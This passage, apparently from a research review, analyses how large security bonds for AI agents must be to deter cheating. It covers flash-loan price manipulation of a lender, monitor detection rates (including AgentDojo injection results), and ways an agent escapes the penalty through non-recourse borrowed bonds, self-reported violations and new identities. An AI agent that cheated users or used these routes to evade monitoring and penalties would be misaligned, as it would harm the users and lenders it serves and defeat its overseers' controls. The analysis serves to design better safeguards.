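Step 1 is standard economics, and the flash loan attacks support step 2. Step 3 is an inference that does not appear in the main papers on bonds for AI agents. The bond sizes in ETH that follow are also inferences, based on the simplified lender that took its collateral price from a single exchange pool.

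An attacker with a flash loan could gain 2,716 ETH from that lender. Suppose the lender serves only agents that have posted a bond, and an agent that cheats loses its bond nine times out of ten. For the attack to lose money on average, the bond must exceed 2,716 / 0.9, or about 3,018 ETH. A bond of 100 ETH would be too small even for an agent that owns 100 ETH and usually makes trades of that size, because the expected penalty would be only 90 ETH, leaving an expected profit of 2,626 ETH from the attack.

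### Does the penalty reach the attacker?

A detection rate of 90% is optimistic for many kinds of work. Hua and colleagues measured an overall rate of 63.6%, but it varied widely between benchmarks. Their system caught more than 90% of successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant malicious instructions for an agent to read. On τ³-bench, which tests customer-service agents, it caught only 16% to 19% of the runs that broke a rule. At a rate of 16.3%, the bond would have to exceed 16,600 ETH. More structured records raised detection on τ³-bench to around 60%.

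The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation. If an honest agent loses its bond with probability f, cheating increases the chance of losing it only by p − f, so the condition becomes

(p − f) × B > G.

With the overall detection rate of 63.6% and false alarm rate of 6.7%, the bond would need to be about 4,770 ETH. If users filed a claim after every false alarm, an honest agent with this bond would lose an average of 320 ETH per session, far more than most jobs could pay. Large bonds are therefore practical only when false alarms are very rare.

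An attacker might also get the forfeited bond back. In Hua and colleagues' system, the bond goes to the user who reports the violation. They acknowledge that an agent's provider could cause violations in its own sessions and collect the bond before real victims file claims. An attacker who expects to recover half the bond this way faces only half the penalty. Destroying part of every forfeited bond would limit this, but it would leave less for the victims.

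A bond does not deter an outsider who hijacks an agent with malicious instructions, because the outsider keeps the proceeds while the provider forfeits the bond. The bond may still encourage the provider to protect the agent better.

Bonds also work poorly against attackers who will sacrifice them to cause damage, as Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that AI agents respond less than humans do to financial, legal and reputational consequences. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests other sanctions, such as removing an agent's access to tools or temporarily excluding it. These don't depend on what the agent values, but they come too late to stop a single large theft, and exclusion does little if the agent can return under a new name.

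### When the gain stays small

The second step fails if the agent cannot get credit. The table shows the bond the example lender would need at a 90% detection rate.

| Money the agent can use, own and borrowed | Largest gain | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ETH | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 ETH | 333 ETH | 370 ETH |
| 2,000 ETH | 2,000 ETH | 2,222 ETH |
| 2,284 ETH or more | 2,716 ETH | 3,018 ETH |

Any agent that can use a flash loan belongs in the last row. For attacks that take hours or days, agents with neither a rich principal nor deposits from many users would mostly belong near the top, because lenders offer them little unsecured credit.

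*A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025) derives a similar relationship between an attacker's capital and the value they can extract from a lending protocol. In its example, an attacker gains nothing from being able to trade in the pool that sets the price if their capital is less than a quarter of the pool's reserve. Above that level, the extractable value rises steeply.

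Most jobs also give an agent nothing to manipulate. An agent that translates documents might take payment and deliver nothing, but a loan would not increase what it could take. A bond of roughly the job's price, adjusted for the chance of detection, may be enough.

A bond also does not deter attacks that do not require the bonded account. If the example lender served everyone, the agent's owner could attack it from a new account without risking the bond. So the bond only has to cover gains that depend on the bonded role, such as those from access to a restricted lender or to users' money.

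### What honest agents can afford

In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues assume that an honest agent earns 6% of the business it handles, so an agent that handles 100 ETH a week would earn 6 ETH. If the agent could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, locking up a bond of 3,018 ETH would cost it about 5.8 ETH a week in forgone returns, almost everything it earned.

Gatta and colleagues use "over-staking" to describe a deposit that costs an honest agent more than its fees. They warn that over-staking could encourage cheating, but leave the problem for future work. Their model requires the deposit to be smaller than the share of business a cheat could take, so the model does not apply to a bond 30 times the agent's weekly business.

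They suggest reducing the cost by paying a return on the deposit or accepting tokens with few other uses. The second idea is risky when the agent can borrow, because the agent may be able to push up the price of a thinly traded token before depositing it, much as Eisenberg inflated his collateral at Mango.

Agents may refuse to post large deposits. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) simulates a market in which the chance that a merchant posts collateral falls from 90% when the amount is negligible to 10% when it equals the full value of the transaction. If the merchant refuses, the customer goes ahead without protection half the time. So if full collateral were required, 10% of transactions would be protected, 45% would proceed unprotected, and 45% would not happen. These percentages follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how real merchants behave. Hu and Rong worry that large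 bonds would leave the market to rich participants, and recommend small bonds that grow as an agent gains privileges.

### Bonds paid for with borrowed money

An agent that cannot afford a bond may try to borrow it. If the lender can claim the agent's other assets, forfeiting the bond still leaves the agent with the debt. With a non-recourse loan, the agent loses only the part of the bond it paid for itself. For an own contribution E, the condition is

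p × E > G.

Suppose an agent posts a bond of 3,100 ETH, 90% of it borrowed without recourse. The agent can lose only its own 310 ETH, so at a 90% detection rate the bond deters only gains below 279 ETH. As with borrowed votes, the account holding the bond doesn't show who would bear the loss.

*Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge* (Dordal i Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi, 2026) is the closest formal treatment, and it studies operators who run Ethereum validators through a liquid staking pool. An operator keeps a fraction of the stake locked as its own collateral and can sell tokens that represent the rest. If the operator then attacks Ethereum, slashing uses up its collateral first, and the token holders bear the remaining loss.

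In their example, an attacker loses 45% of its stake to slashing, and the price of ETH falls by 40%. If the attacker has to keep the whole stake, then by their formula the penalty deters any attack worth less than 76.5% of it. With collateral of 7.5%, which Lido required in December 2025 from operators in the part of its pool open to anyone, the threshold falls to about 12%. With no collateral, it is about 5%.

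Buyers who suspect an attack will pay less for the tokens, which partly restores deterrence. But the token's price in ETH does not reflect the damage to ETH itself. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues conclude that collateral requirements alone may not prevent attacks, and suggest screening operators, restricting who can join, or holding reserves. Tzinas and Zindros (2023) described earlier the conflict of interest between validators and the people whose money they stake.

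Lock-up periods stop an agent from funding its bond with a flash loan. The lock-up must also last longer than victims need to notice a violation and file a claim. In Hua and colleagues' system, the contract sets the payout aside as soon as a user files a claim.

A longer lock-up does not ensure that the agent bears the loss. Stake in a liquid staking pool stays locked even after the operator sells the tokens that represent it. *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?* (2020) models validators who borrow against their own stake up to a fixed fraction. If an agent could borrow 80% of a 3,018 ETH bond without recourse, it could keep the loan, forfeit the bond and lose only about 604 ETH.

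**Proof of unborrowed funds** is hard to provide for the same reason. A designer could trace the deposit and reject money that came directly from a lending protocol, but the blockchain does not show private loans or agreements in which someone else promises to cover the loss. The agent could also take a loan after making the deposit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* suggests deposits of computing time or credits, but an agent could obtain these on its principal's account and pay later or not at all.

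**Guarantors who monitor the agent** could make a borrowed bond useful. In the proposal by Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, an insurer posts most of the bond, charges a premium and gets access to the agent's private records. The agent may also deposit a deductible, which the insurer keeps if the agent misbehaves. Assuming perfect detection, Hu and Chen require

deductible + value of the agent's future business > G.

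The insurer's stake must at least equal the victims' loss. In the lending example, that loss is about 4,300 ETH, because the lender is left with tokens worth only about 700 ETH at their original price. Even with insurance, an agent whose future business was worth 200 ETH would need a deductible of more than 2,516 ETH. Insurance therefore guarantees compensation but does not reduce the amount the agent must risk.

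The insurer has a strong reason to stop the agent from cheating, but it must act in advance because a flash loan attack is over before anyone can read a log. Hu and Chen suggest that an insurer could check, for example, that the agent never transfers more than 1 ETH. Like a daily budget, this rule might miss a flash loan, so the insurer would also need to control which contracts the agent can call.

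Few insurers offer this kind of cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze) reports that large insurers such as AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard business policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risks of advanced AI agents as largely unpriced. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is often unclear who should bear the losses agents cause.

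### Alternatives to a larger bond

Designers can also reduce the possible gain or add other penalties. The table shows several options for the lending example, assuming a 90% chance of detection.

| Approach | Assumption | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Bond against the calculated gain | The attacker gains 2,716 ETH | 3,018 ETH |
| Bond against everything the lender holds | The attacker could take all 5,000 ETH | 5,556 ETH |
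| Cap each agent's loan | No agent can borrow more than 100 ETH from the lender | 111 ETH |
| Prevent outside borrowing | The agent can use only its own 1,000 ETH | 370 ETH |
| Delay settlement | Anyone who detects the cheat can reverse it in full | 302 ETH |
| Make the principal liable | A court has a 50% chance of recovering the lender's 4,300 ETH loss | About 630 ETH |

**Sizing the bond by reachable value** protects even against an agent with unlimited credit. An attacker who sold most of the purchased tokens back to the pool could take more than 2,716 ETH, so the lender's full 5,000 ETH is a safer basis for the bond. But few honest borrowers would lock up a 5,556 ETH bond to use a lender that has only 5,000 ETH.

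Capping loans reduces how much an attacker can gain. Opening more accounts would not help the attacker, because each would need its own bond. This protection fails if one bond covers several protocols, since an agent could cheat them all and lose the bond only once. Hua and colleagues mention that restaking, which reuses deposits in this way, could reduce costs.

**Restricting borrowing by contract** takes little extra work if the agent already uses an account that enforces rules. But an accomplice with an unrestricted account could use a flash loan to distort the price, and the restricted agent could then borrow from the lender at that price without taking a flash loan itself. The lender therefore also has to protect its price source or limit how much it lends.

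**Delaying settlement** works because an agent caught in time loses the gain as well as the bond. It keeps the gain only if it escapes detection, so the condition is

p × B > (1 − p) × G.

This reduces the required bond by the detection rate, so a 90% rate cuts it by 90% and a 16% rate by only 16%. Delaying the lender's payout also prevents the attacker from using the loan to repay a flash loan. The main drawback is that honest borrowers have to wait too.

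Someone must also be able to reach the money, as Hyperliquid could in the JELLY attack. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard in which a customer pays for a job in advance and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. The standard protects the customer's payment, but not money the agent takes from another protocol.

**Making the principal liable** adds a second penalty. If a court recovers damages D with probability s, deterrence requires

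p × B + s × D > G.

If the principal is anonymous or has no assets, the second term is zero and the bond must again exceed 3,018 ETH. Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms for low-risk tasks but tie agents to legal entities for high-risk ones. That would identify the responsible party before an attack, but a court might still rule in the principal's favor, as Eisenberg's acquittal suggests.

Contracts can also limit liability. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Those terms apply between the companies and their customers, so they do not determine what a customer owes a third party harmed by its agent.

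### What research on agent bonds says about borrowing

Research from 2025 and 2026 on staking, insurance and trust between AI agents barely covers how borrowing affects the size of a bond. Hu and Chen take the gain from misbehavior as given. Gatta and colleagues' model limits the gain to business already entrusted to the agent, so a loan cannot increase it. Hua and colleagues do not model how large payouts and reserves should be.

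Hu and Rong come closest to an answer, though they don't mention loans. They warn that a bond fails when the gain exceeds the largest possible penalty, and recommend basing bonds for high-risk tasks on the worst-case loss. This works if the designer includes borrowed money in the worst case. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* similarly calls for security proportional to the value at risk, with ordering a pizza as a low-stakes example. But an agent that orders pizza from an unrestricted account can do much more than that, so the designer should consider everything the account allows.

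*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) sizes the bond to compensate users for harm. In its simulations, raising the bond from half the maximum payout per claim to the full maximum reduced uncompensated harm from 6,260 to 4,760 units. Larger bonds did not reduce it further because the payout limit then capped compensation. The paper recommends a bond of ten times the maximum payout where up to about ten claims may arrive together. A bond of that size could compensate users for ordinary failures but still be much too small to deter an agent that could gain more by cheating.

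Other papers discuss borrowing by agents but do not use it to set a bond. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes flash loans as a tool for agents and a threat to them. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) has 15 AI borrowers trade a token that also serves as their collateral. The lender values the collateral at the price after each trade, so a purchase slightly raises the buyer's borrowing limit. The largest purchase the agents can make, 5 of the pool's 1,000 tokens, raises the price by about 1%.

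The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) finds that most work on trust between agents still consists of proposals, single prototypes and narrow protocols. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) leaves to future research how to calibrate penalties so that they minimize the harm from misbehavior and still leave every honest agent better off participating than staying out. If an agent earns 6 ETH a week and could borrow enough to take 2,716 ETH, a bond alone may not achieve both.
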